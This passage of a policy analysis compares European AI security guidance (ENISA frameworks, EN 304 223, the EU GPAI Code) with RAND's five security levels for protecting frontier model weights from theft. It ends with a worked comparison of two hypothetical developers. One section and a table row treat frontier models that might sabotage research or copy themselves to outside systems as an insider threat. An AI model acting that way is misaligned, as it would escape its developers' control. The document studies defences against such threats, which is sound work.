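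ENISA's threat descriptions leave out the strength of the attacker, which is the most important omission for a frontier developer. A few weeks of work may be enough to keep out someone with a downloaded script, while keeping out a foreign intelligence service may take years and a redesign of the data centre. A developer that had done only the first could still claim to have addressed "Model Disclosure", unless a specification stated which attackers the developer's defences have to stop, for example on a graded scale.

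## ENISA's good-practice frameworks for securing AI

ENISA's 2020 catalogue described threats to AI but offered no measures against them. The agency later addressed protection in a list of controls (December 2021), a review of standards (March 2023) and a general framework (June 2023). Their guidance on preventing the theft of model weights consists mostly of references to ordinary information security standards. This advice is sound but leaves the details to other bodies.

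### The 2021 list of controls

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) helps project teams work out which attacks could affect their machine learning system and choose defences. ENISA drew on more than 200 publications and on the working group behind the 2020 catalogue. It then connected four lists:

- 40 common algorithms, sorted by the data they use and the way they learn;
- six threats, such as poisoning, with seven narrower sub-threats;
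- the vulnerabilities that each threat exploits;
- 37 controls against those vulnerabilities, of which 11 are organisational, 10 technical and 16 specific to machine learning.

A team worried about poisoning would find, under that threat, the vulnerability "no detection of poisoned samples in the training dataset" and, next to it, the control of cleaning the dataset of suspicious samples. An annex suggests techniques, such as RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which tests how a training example affects the model and discards the example if it makes the model worse. For controls that are not specific to machine learning, the annex refers to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 and to NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

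ENISA's framework is weakest in its treatment of algorithms, because it ties threats and controls to ten stages of a model's life but hardly ever to a type of algorithm. ENISA concludes that the controls suit all algorithms and that only some techniques depend on the type. Its list of algorithms runs from linear regression to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. ENISA oddly files GPT-3 under classification (sorting inputs into categories), although the model generates text. A team with a large language model can skip the list and start from the threats.

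### From model disclosure to a named control

ENISA defines the sub-threat "model disclosure" as a leak of a model's internals (its parameter values). This covers stolen weights more clearly than the 2020 entry did. ENISA also identifies the risk at every stage from model design to monitoring, whereas the catalogue had linked model parameters only to training.

Model disclosure belongs to a broader threat, "model or data disclosure", which has vulnerabilities and controls of its own:

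| Threat | Vulnerability | Control | Suggested implementation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model or data disclosure | Poor management of access rights | Role-based access with least privilege | Separate duties; manage users' identities |
| Model or data disclosure | Weak access protection for model components | Follow policies on identity, authentication and access | Multi-factor authentication; checks on devices that connect remotely |
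| Model or data disclosure | Disclosure scenarios that nobody has identified | Risk analysis | Establish a formal method |
| Model or data disclosure | No process for keeping components secure | Maintain security levels over time | Regular audits of critical areas, with an action plan after each |
| Model or data disclosure | Unprotected sensitive data in test environments | Protect test environments | Remove or disguise sensitive data |
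| Model disclosure | Too much information available about the model | Reduce that information | A classification policy |
| Model disclosure | Too much information in the model's outputs | Reduce the information in outputs | Gradient masking |

The controls specifically for model disclosure do little against theft. A classification policy labels information by sensitivity, so it would mark the weights as secret without protecting them. Gradient masking, which hides how small changes to an input affect the output, may hinder someone who studies the model from outside, but not someone who copies the file. ENISA notes that attackers often need very little information.

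These two controls match neither of the causes ENISA names for model disclosure, which are human error and a contract with a third party whose security is too weak. ENISA has a control for suppliers' security but lists it under compromised components and malfunctions, so someone who read only the rows on disclosure would miss it.

The broader rows are more useful. Separation of duties, for example, divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. One engineer might have to request an export of the weights and another approve it, which ETSI's specification for computing platforms does not require. But ENISA only names the principle. It doesn't mention exports of weights or specify how many people may have access, and it cites the ISO and NIST documents without the relevant control numbers, so an engineer would have to search both to find out what to do.

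ENISA also leaves out threats to supporting infrastructure, where most ordinary thefts would begin, and tells readers to apply general security standards as well. It says risk analysis should consider attackers' motivations, which the later UK Code of Practice does not ask for because the UK government moved that point to the guide.

ENISA acknowledges that adaptive attackers may get round some of its controls, that researchers have no standard way to compare the AI-specific ones, and that security often reduces performance. Differential privacy, for instance, limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data, but it can greatly reduce the model's performance. These problems mostly concern the controls specific to machine learning. Assessors can already test multi-factor authentication, by contrast, and using it doesn't make a model less accurate.

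ENISA does not appear to have revised or replaced the 2021 document, as its online list of AI publications showed no new edition in September 2025. The list did include studies of two uses of AI, reading medical images and forecasting electricity demand. These studies are in line with ENISA's 2021 advice to look at specific cases next, but neither use closely resembles running a frontier model.

### How far general standards fit AI

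ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (March 2023) surveys existing, draft and planned standards. Its starting point is that "what is applicable to software could be applicable to AI", as quoted in *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation* (2023). ENISA argued that organisations can use general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 for AI, according to Cybil Portal's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standarisation* (2023). It also saw a need for guidance on how to apply them.

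This starting point works well for weights, because a weight file is valuable data on a computer and security teams have long experience protecting such data. It works less well for indirect prompt injection, in which every access control may function correctly while the model follows an attacker's instructions.

But ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly a standard for managing risk. A certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying and treating its risks, but the company still decides which risks to accept. Two certified developers could therefore protect their weights against very different attackers. The word "proportionate" in EN 304 223 creates the same problem, and applying ISO/IEC 27001 to AI does not solve it.

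ENISA and contemporary summaries of its work name several gaps:

- **Terms and guidance.** ENISA called for standard terminology on AI cybersecurity and more help for users of existing standards.
- **Assessment.** Standards for checking compliance may need further development, particularly on tools and assessors' competence, according to ENISA's press release, *Mind the gap in standardisation of cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*.
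- **Overlapping laws.** The same release says that standards should take account of how different laws interact. Its example is the Cyber Resilience Act, then a proposal, on the security of products with digital elements.
- **Immature subjects.** Researchers were still studying some aspects of cybersecurity, so these might not be ready for full standardisation, as Mondaq's *AI cybersecurity and standardisation* reports.

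ETSI has since addressed the first gap with its vocabulary of threats and implementation guide. The assessment gap has lasted longer, since ETSI's assessment specification still seems to be unpublished. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, may help. According to its catalogue entry, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given goal. The draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027.

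ENISA's September 2025 list includes no revised edition of its survey. The agency wrote the survey while the AI Act was still a proposal, before legislators had agreed on the duty to protect systemic-risk models, so the survey can't show whether today's standards would satisfy that duty.

### The three layers of the 2023 framework

The Commission also asked ENISA to identify good practices and find out what national authorities were doing about AI security. The result came out in June 2023. Polemi and Praça (2023), in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, recommend treating AI security as an addition to the security work an organisation already does. They arrange the work in three layers:

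| Layer | What an organisation does | Main standards, guidance and tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Cybersecurity foundations | Lists the assets in the computing environment that hosts the AI, analyses their risks and chooses countermeasures | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, Critical Security Controls, ENISA's yearly threat landscape, Common Criteria |
| II. AI-specific practices | Repeats the analysis for the AI system's data, models and processes, and adds controls | ENISA's 2020 and 2021 documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ETSI's reports, MITRE ATLAS, Counterfit |
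| III. Sector-specific practices | Adds measures for the industry in which the AI operates | Guidance for energy, health, cars and telecommunications |

A hospital that uses AI to read scans could apply the first layer by securing its network, servers and staff accounts. For the second, it could check the training scans for tampering and restrict access to the model. For the third, it could consult the EU's guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices.

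Layer I includes an analysis of possible attackers by their means, motive and opportunity. Polemi and Praça refer to 11 types of attacker that ENISA defined in 2021, but say that no classification is universally accepted and that AI needs a better one. They also say that evaluation methods for certifying AI products are "not available yet", but they recommend the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, for equipment that hosts AI, such as a server holding models.

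Starting with the foundations makes sense. Polemi and Praça cite a study of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry, in which most of the reported attacks involved ordinary infrastructure. Only 2.1% concerned evasion (inputs designed to fool a model) and 1.4% poisoning. The study is from 2022, before chatbots and prompt injection became widespread, so the proportions may have changed. Even so, a frontier developer with badly protected servers would gain little from more sophisticated model defences.

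Most of the tools at Layer II concern attacks on a model's behaviour. MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attackers' techniques, compiled from real cases and demonstrations. Counterfit, from Microsoft, automates security tests of AI systems. Polemi and Praça recommend access control and federated learning against model or data disclosure. Federated learning trains a model on several servers without moving the data they hold. This protects the data, but each server normally needs a copy of the model to train, which could make it harder for a developer to keep its weights secret.

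Layer II also defines threats very broadly, including bias and a lack of transparency. These are real problems, but a security team that puts them in the same risk assessment as theft needs a way to compare them. Polemi and Praça acknowledge that no widely accepted scale exists.

Layer III has no guidance for AI developers as an industry. Polemi and Praça included only sectors for which they found relevant guidelines, so a frontier developer could use only Layers I and II.

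### Reassessing threats over a model's life

Polemi and Praça argue that a risk assessment made before release can go out of date because some AI systems continue to learn afterwards. They want organisations to keep reassessing risks from concept to decommissioning, combine this with anomaly detection, and continue to assess compliance.

They do not specify how often to do this or what should trigger a new assessment. They describe traditional methods as inadequate and call for new ones. *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)* (Polemi, 2023), presented at ETSI's security conference that October, still listed dynamic risk measurement among the challenges. EN 304 223 is more specific, requiring organisations to reconsider threats when they add or change a setting.

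Continued learning is also a poor trigger for reassessing the risk of weight theft. A deployed language model's weights usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version, but the risk of theft can change from week to week. The developer may move copies to another cloud provider or give a new team access, or attackers may get better tools. A useful rule for weights would name events like these as triggers for reassessment.

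### What national authorities reported

ENISA surveyed national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI. The survey had 30 questions, 14 of them mandatory, in five areas: education, research and testing, cooperation, infrastructure, and regulation. The agency received ten replies, apparently from ten of the EU's 27 member states.

Few of the ten had anything specific to AI security in place:

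- Two provided guidance on security and risk management over an AI system's life, and one offered organisations a self-assessment tool.
- Three had test environments where companies could try out their products, but none of these was specific to AI.
- Three said that organisations should report AI incidents through the usual cybersecurity channels.
- One published criteria for assessing cybersecurity in the cloud, including for AI.
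- One required public bodies and larger companies to keep a register of their AI systems with the measures taken to use them safely.
- None reported AI-specific security metrics that companies had to use, a duty to reassess AI risks dynamically, or dedicated auditors for AI security.

Most of the authorities had not yet told companies about any cybersecurity requirements for AI products, and expected the AI Act to provide guidance. Polemi and Praça concluded that the authorities' readiness was low.

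Ten replies are too few for a reliable picture of the EU, and authorities with little to report may have been less likely to answer. The authorities also reported only what they did, not how well it worked. The conclusion is still believable for the period before the AI Act passed, but it doesn't show how ready the authorities are in 2026. Polemi and Praça recommended repeating the survey periodically, which would show whether the authorities have caught up.

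### The framework's place in EN 304 223

ETSI and ENISA cite each other's work. Polemi and Praça list five reports from ETSI's old industry group among the relevant standards. EN 304 223 cites the Multilayer Framework as background reading for four of its 13 principles.

This is a missed opportunity, at least for weight theft, because the framework starts from the general security standards that EN 304 223 does not require. If ETSI had made Layer I a requirement, an assessor could have asked a developer for a full risk analysis of the systems that hold its weights. But ETSI would first have had to turn the framework's advice into requirements that an organisation can pass or fail, because Polemi and Praça did not write it that way.

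### What ENISA's advisers asked for

Two years after the Multilayer Framework, ENISA's Advisory Group, whose opinions do not bind the agency, asked ENISA to write "a practical guide outlining best practices for securing AI systems" (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, 2025). The paper cites the 2020 catalogue but does not mention the Multilayer Framework, so the group probably did not think the framework met the need for such a guide.

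Their other requests include:

- a risk management toolbox, with a simple worksheet for small companies that have no security management system;
- a table bringing together the cybersecurity requirements of different EU laws;
- a process for reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems;
- procedures for restoring AI systems after an attack, including retraining models without leaving a backdoor behind;
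- standard contract clauses on AI security, with a way to check that suppliers comply.

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues want separate minimum standards for different types of AI system, organisation and use, instead of a single baseline. This is the request most relevant to a frontier developer. They also want measurable objectives, benchmarks and templates for checking compliance. They suggest ENISA could derive these from existing standards, or a private body could oversee them, as Euro NCAP does with safety ratings for cars. The EU might then require a minimum result before a system could enter the market.

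Unlike EN 304 223, a baseline for frontier developers would not have to suit small companies too. The group seems to have had frontier developers partly in mind. It lists model theft, accidental leakage and unauthorised releases as risks, and suggests that ENISA could advise on cybersecurity requirements for systemic-risk models. It does not propose any requirements itself.

The group also warned that ENISA needs its own skills and a long-term strategy for AI security, and that extra projects in a work programme would not be enough. An agency without specialists could still compile other people's advice, but it would struggle to judge how many people should have access to a frontier model's weights.

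ENISA does not appear to have published the guide or the baselines. In its July 2026 note on frontier AI, ENISA promised to refine and expand its recommendations, but these mainly concern defence against attackers who use AI. For service providers, ENISA cites its 2025 guidance on NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which covers subjects such as incident handling and supply chains. ENISA also writes in the note that suitable safeguards for models with advanced cyber capabilities still "need to be identified". In its Action Plan, the Commission promises further guidance from the third quarter of 2026, but this guidance is not about securing AI models, so it would not replace the guide that the advisers requested.

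### Borrowed advice or a shared entry point

ENISA's frameworks mostly collect what other bodies have written. In the 2021 document, the practical advice on access control comes from ISO and NIST. Much of the Multilayer Framework consists of short descriptions with links, and its third layer is largely a reading list. A frontier developer's security team will already know ISO/IEC 27001 and probably MITRE ATLAS, so it will learn little about protecting weights from a pointer to either.

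In the framework's defence, it was not written mainly for such a team. Most of the authorities that answered ENISA's survey had no AI security guidance. Their officials could benefit from a single document that explained where to start, which standards covered what, and why a secure AI model still needs a secure server. New rules might even have made things worse by giving authorities more documents to reconcile. Polemi and Praça thought that authorities and companies needed targeted guidelines and tools more than new standards or laws.

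This defence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. National authorities have since found another way to share advice, with Canada, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and others co-signing French guidance on a risk-based approach to AI security, according to Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*. A shared entry point also needs regular updates to lead readers to the right documents. The framework still lists ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in December 2023, as under development. Its list of ETSI documents ends in 2022, so an official who relied on it today would not learn that EN 304 223 exists.

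## What a security specification for a frontier model must state

EN 304 223 and ENISA's frameworks name many kinds of protection but don't specify how strong that protection must be. Two other publications come closer to doing so. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary text that spells out the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, including cybersecurity protection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security against five classes of attacker. Together they show what a security specification would have to contain, though neither is a complete one.

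### How frontier models differ from ordinary AI systems

The weights of a frontier model are valuable on their own, unlike a bank's fraud detection model, which is worth little to a thief who doesn't have the bank's customers. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only hardware and the model's architecture to use them, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

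The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the possible thieves of a frontier model as ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. It also notes that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, so a developer may have to defend against attack methods it doesn't know about.

Much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on outsiders, especially if the thief redistributed an unrestricted copy at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The developer's own losses are therefore a poor guide to how much protection is enough, and past cases don't help much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

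Finally, the model itself may work against its developer. Companies use models to write code and run experiments on their own systems, which gives the models some of the access an employee has. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specifically against this threat yet, but they expect defences against state attackers to help.

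### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method is for each class of attacker. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. For example, eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states, so a company concerned only about criminals does not need to defend against those eight.

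Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce RAND's definitions of the attackers:

| Level | Attackers | People, time and budget | Examples of measures added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; external security reviews |
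| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make weights harder to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
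| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

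The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The two highest levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

### What others have built on the levels

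The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points developers to the five levels and links them to US government catalogues of security controls. A company that already follows one of these catalogues can use the links to estimate which level it meets.

Thiergart and colleagues have come closest to writing a specification. Their task force includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, and its first draft, from March 2026, adds requirements for SL5 to NIST 800-53. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants a company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

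In the draft, every system that handles weights directly sits in a "weight enclave", an isolated zone inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code can run there. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. The draft identifies gaps in its own approach, including uncertainty about whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

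In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model. An employee can pass these on in a short conversation, so they are much harder to contain than terabytes of weights. A company may reasonably choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a strictly partitioned facility for running models and says that companies could build it now with proven technology. The facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and not for general service.

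### The security commitment in the EU Code

In Commitment 6 of the EU Code, providers agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. Measure 6.1 requires a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors the protections are meant to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The provider must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

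Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet this goal, including those in Appendix 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the appendix in full. Its first part covers ordinary security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and software updates. The next three parts deal with weights, the interfaces to them, and insiders:

| Subject | Objective | Measure |
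| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased weights | Account for every stored copy | Secure internal registry of all devices and locations |
| Unreleased weights | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on all storage devices, with alerts |
| Unreleased weights | Prevent access in transport and storage | Encryption as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip) |
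| Unreleased weights | Prevent access in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use and only to non-persistent memory |
| Unreleased weights | Prevent access during use | Confidential computing as appropriate |
| Unreleased weights | Prevent physical access | Entry for required personnel only; regular inspections |
| Interfaces | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation of software and people, checked at least every six months |
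| Interfaces | Reduce vulnerabilities and leaks | Thorough review by a security team, automated code reviews, or both |
| Interfaces | Reduce the risk of theft | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output rate |
| Interfaces | Reduce risks from insiders and hijacked accounts | A limit on how many people have non-hardened access |
| Insiders | Stop people who seek a job to gain access | Background checks on employees and contractors |
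| Insiders | Raise awareness | Training on recognising and reporting insider threats |
| Insiders | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines |
| Insiders | Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering |

The last part covers testing and detection. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

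The European Commission has begun to interpret the EU Code, but apparently not this security commitment. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account of a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code, doesn't mention security measures. Providers therefore have to work out for themselves what the appendix means by "as appropriate", a phrase it uses five times.

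### Six items for a specification

A specification for frontier models should cover the six items below. The figures in the examples are only illustrations.

| Item | Example of a requirement that meets it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Assets covered | The developer shall register the location of every stored copy of its weights, including unreleased models and intermediate copies saved during training. |
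| 2. Attackers to withstand | The protections shall stop ten experienced professionals with six months and $1 million, and any single employee, from copying the weights. |
| 3. Measures exact enough to check | No more than 20 named people shall have access to decrypted weights, and two of them shall approve every export. |
| 4. Protections that rise with capability | The developer shall reach the next security level before it uses or releases a model that passes a stated test of cyberattack skill. |
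| 5. Independent testing and evidence | Every year, an outside team with the stated attacker's resources shall try to copy the weights and shall report the results to the regulator. |
| 6. Triggers for revision | The developer shall reassess its protections every 12 months, and within 30 days of a breach, a move to a new data centre or a marked rise in a model's tested abilities. |

### Assets and attackers

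A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a specification must cover every copy. RAND's 38 attack methods include targeting additional, less secure copies. The EU Code's registry should include intermediate training copies, although the text doesn't mention them by name. Protection must also continue until the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights, even after the model is retired.

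Commitment 6 of the EU Code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would download the better model instead. But the Code doesn't define how to compare capabilities when a model is worse than the downloadable one at most tasks but better at a dangerous one. The exemption could also apply soon after release if ENISA is right that open models catch up within 9 to 12 months.

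A specification also has to state how strong an attacker the protections must stop, which ENISA's catalogue leaves out. The EU Code requires the provider to name the attackers but sets no minimum strength for them. It doesn't name states, although "other expected threat actors" could include them. An earlier draft seems to have been stricter, since a template for developers that apparently followed the third draft required security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The template came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) also wrote a version for the final text, and the summary of that version refers only to "threat actors".

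Without a minimum, companies can make promises that nobody can test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider that cites RAND and promises to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The review gave that provider 0% for quantitative security thresholds. RAND's figures for people, time and money would have made the promise much clearer, though they are a simplification. SL3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees, although the two call for partly different defences, so a specification should name insiders separately.

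### Measures and rising levels

Two assessors would probably agree on whether a developer encrypts its weights with 256-bit security or checks access rights every six months. They could easily disagree on whether it meets the EU Code's rule on limiting the number of people with non-hardened access, because the rule gives no number. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A specification writer will have to choose a figure without a consensus, and could allow a higher one where staff can use the weights only through an interface that prevents copying.

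Arithmetic makes limits on outgoing data easier to justify. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Someone could steal them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in under half an hour. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about six months, which gives the security team time to notice. That slower connection still carries some 20,000 words of text a second, enough for an internal research model but probably not for a service with millions of users. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their own limit may rule out training one model across several sites.

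Requiring SL5 for every model would waste a great deal of money, so the required level has to depend on what a model can do. Under the EU Code, providers define measurable capability tiers, describe the security they would need at each, and estimate when they will reach the next one. But each provider decides which protections belong to which tier, and RAND doesn't match levels to models either. A specification would have to set the level for each model, and a regulator would need a way to check the capability tests. The EU evaluation capacity announced in the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) might help once it is running, which the Commission expects in 2027.

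Timing matters as much as the security level. A developer can't wait for a dangerous result in a capability test before starting to build a shielded data centre. The estimates that the EU Code requires are useful for this reason, and a specification could add a deadline for starting work on the next level.

### Testing and revision

A developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own security, but the EU Code requires independent external reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the provider to judge its own expertise. The Code also calls for frequent red teaming as appropriate, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and tests of employees' integrity. Providers must give the AI Office any external security reviews they have.

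RAND is more demanding and includes external reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, an elite outside team with substantial funding gets access to the system's design and code and also simulates an insider. At SL4, testers try to extract the weights by hand and with automated tools. No test can fully imitate the attackers at SL5, because a developer can't hire 1,000 people whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge, so an assessor would have to rely partly on analysing the design.

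Even good protections go out of date. The EU Code requires providers to reassess their overall risk framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Such reasons include serious incidents, near misses, weakened protections and new capabilities in a model. A specification could adopt these triggers almost unchanged and set a deadline for responding to each.

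The specification also needs to be updated over time. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter recommended regular updates, for instance every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. Confidential computing shows why updates are needed. RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024, and the EU Code listed it as a measure a year later. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial chips, whose makers don't claim that the chips resist physical attacks.

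### The objection to detailed public requirements

Some security teams will object to a specification this exact. Like any set of prescribed measures, it could go out of date and help attackers prepare. RAND also warns that a fixed list could distract a company from its own weaknesses.

These are reasons to be careful about which details to publish. The levels, the definitions of the attackers and the test methods can be public. Each company's configuration can stay private, including where it keeps its keys, what sets off an alarm and which staff have access. An assessor or regulator can inspect those details in confidence. Attackers can already read RAND's measures and the SL5 draft, and a developer's limit on outgoing data still applies when they know about it.

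RAND also describes the opposite danger, that a company can follow a very flexible framework and still be insecure. This seems the greater risk for a frontier model, because outsiders have no other way to tell how well the developer protects its weights.

Some drawbacks remain. A developer that publicly claims SL3 also reveals that it may not withstand a foreign intelligence service, so it may be wiser to report the level only to the regulator. The levels will also become outdated, though more slowly than a list of products. If AI tools let ten people do what once took a hundred, the definition of SL3 can stay the same, but reaching it will require stricter measures.

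## Applying the European documents to the theft of a frontier model's weights

Suppose two companies, Developer A and Developer B, have each trained a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each model's weights take up about 1 terabyte. Both companies keep their weights secret, rent machines from a cloud company and sell access to the model through an API. They protect the weights very differently, and an assessor who works from the European documents should be able to show the difference.

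### A file that takes 13 minutes or 1,000 days to copy

At Developer A, 400 employees can reach the weights with their ordinary logins. The company encrypts the stored file, but its system decrypts it for anyone on the access list. Developer B has only 40 people on its list. It also isolates the machines that hold the weights and limits the data leaving them to 1 gigabyte a day.

A thief who took over one of A's accounts could copy the file over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. At B, copying the whole file through the capped channel would take about 1,000 days. After a year the thief would have just over a third of the file, and that part would not run as a model. By then, if ENISA's estimate of 9 to 12 months is right, anyone might be able to download an equally good model.

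The length of the access list matters too. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being compromised, through a stolen password or a disloyal owner. The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is then about 33% at A and 4% at B. The rate is invented, and real break-ins are not independent, but a list ten times as long gives a thief many more accounts to target.

B's arrangement has its own weaknesses. A thief could round each parameter to half a byte, which often makes a model only slightly worse, and finish the theft in 500 days. The cap also doesn't stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive and walking out with it. If answers to customers leave by the same channel, the cap limits B's business too. One gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of text, so B could send 100,000 customers about 1,700 words a day each, but it could not serve tens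 of millions of people.

Even so, B's weights are much harder to steal.

### Six parts of EN 304 223 applied to both developers

The table applies the most relevant parts of ETSI's standard to the two companies, with some plausible details added.

| Provision | Developer A | Developer B | Does the wording separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.2.1-4.2: proportionate protections for confidential weights (requirement) | Encryption and logins | Isolation, a cap and a short access list | Only if the assessor decides that A's measures are too weak |
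| 5.2.2-1: evaluate access control and identify appropriate measures (requirement) | A yearly review of staff roles | A review that led to the limit of 40 people | No |
| 5.2.2-2: controls against attacks through the API (requirement) | A limit on each customer's requests | The same limit, plus the cap | No |
| 5.2.2-3: separate environments for development and tuning, with least privilege (requirement) | A separate environment, open to 400 people | A separate environment, open to 40 | Possibly, through "least privilege" |
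| 5.2.2-6: cloud contracts that support these requirements (recommendation) | The cloud company's standard contract | A contract that forbids changes to the cap | No |
| 5.4.2: log actions (requirement) and analyse the logs (recommendation) | Logs that nobody reads | Logs that staff read every day | No, because reading them is optional |

The provision on weights does not specify what protection has to be proportionate to. It could be the value of the weights, the harm a thief could do with them, or the cost of protecting them. A would choose the cost. A could also point out that ETSI's implementation guide proposes encryption, access control and monitoring for sensitive data, and that A has some form of each.

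The stricter provision on sensitive data doesn't settle the matter either. It requires protection against "unauthorized access", but A has authorised all 400 people, so one of them could copy the file without gaining access improperly.

The least-privilege provision gives an assessor the best chance of failing A. The assessor could ask why each person on the list needs the decrypted file, and A would struggle to justify access for accountants, for example. But if all 400 are researchers who work on the model, A will answer that they need it. The assessor could reply that B's researchers do similar work through an interface that lets them run the model without copying it. This is a good argument, but another assessor might not accept it, because the standard does not require a developer to match its competitors' best practice. The provision also covers only the development and tuning environments,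 although the servers that answer customers hold the weights too.

A may even do better than B under the provision on access control. Suppose B isolated its machines years ago because its chief engineer insisted, and has not reviewed the decision since. A would have more to show the assessor because it has a 60-page evaluation, even though that evaluation changed nothing.

The API provision is aimed at model extraction, and an employee who copies the file never uses the API.

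The recommendation on cloud contracts refers to "the above requirements", meaning those on infrastructure, which don't include a cap on outgoing data. B could therefore sign a contract that follows the recommendation but lets the cloud company's technicians lift the cap.

Logs are far more useful to B than to A because B's capped channel slows copying enough for B to detect a theft before much of the file is gone. If A read its logs every morning, it would usually discover a 13-minute theft hours after it ended. If B read its logs only once a week, a thief could have taken at most 7 gigabytes through the capped channel, or 0.7% of the file. EN 304 223 doesn't address copying speed, so it gives an assessor no reason to consider logging and the cap together.

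Both developers can therefore make a respectable case that they conform. A could even get the better result, although its weights are easier to steal. If B had neglected to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, it would fail a clear requirement, while A, with a policy on its website, might pass. A customer who compared the two results would then choose A.

An experienced assessor would question A closely about its 400 logins, and nothing in EN 304 223 prevents that. Auditors in other fields apply words such as "reasonable" every day, but they can usually rely on past cases and settled custom. Neither exists yet for model weights, and even RAND's experts could not agree on how many people should have access. An assessor who failed A would therefore have almost no outside support for the decision.

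### The same two developers under ENISA's documents

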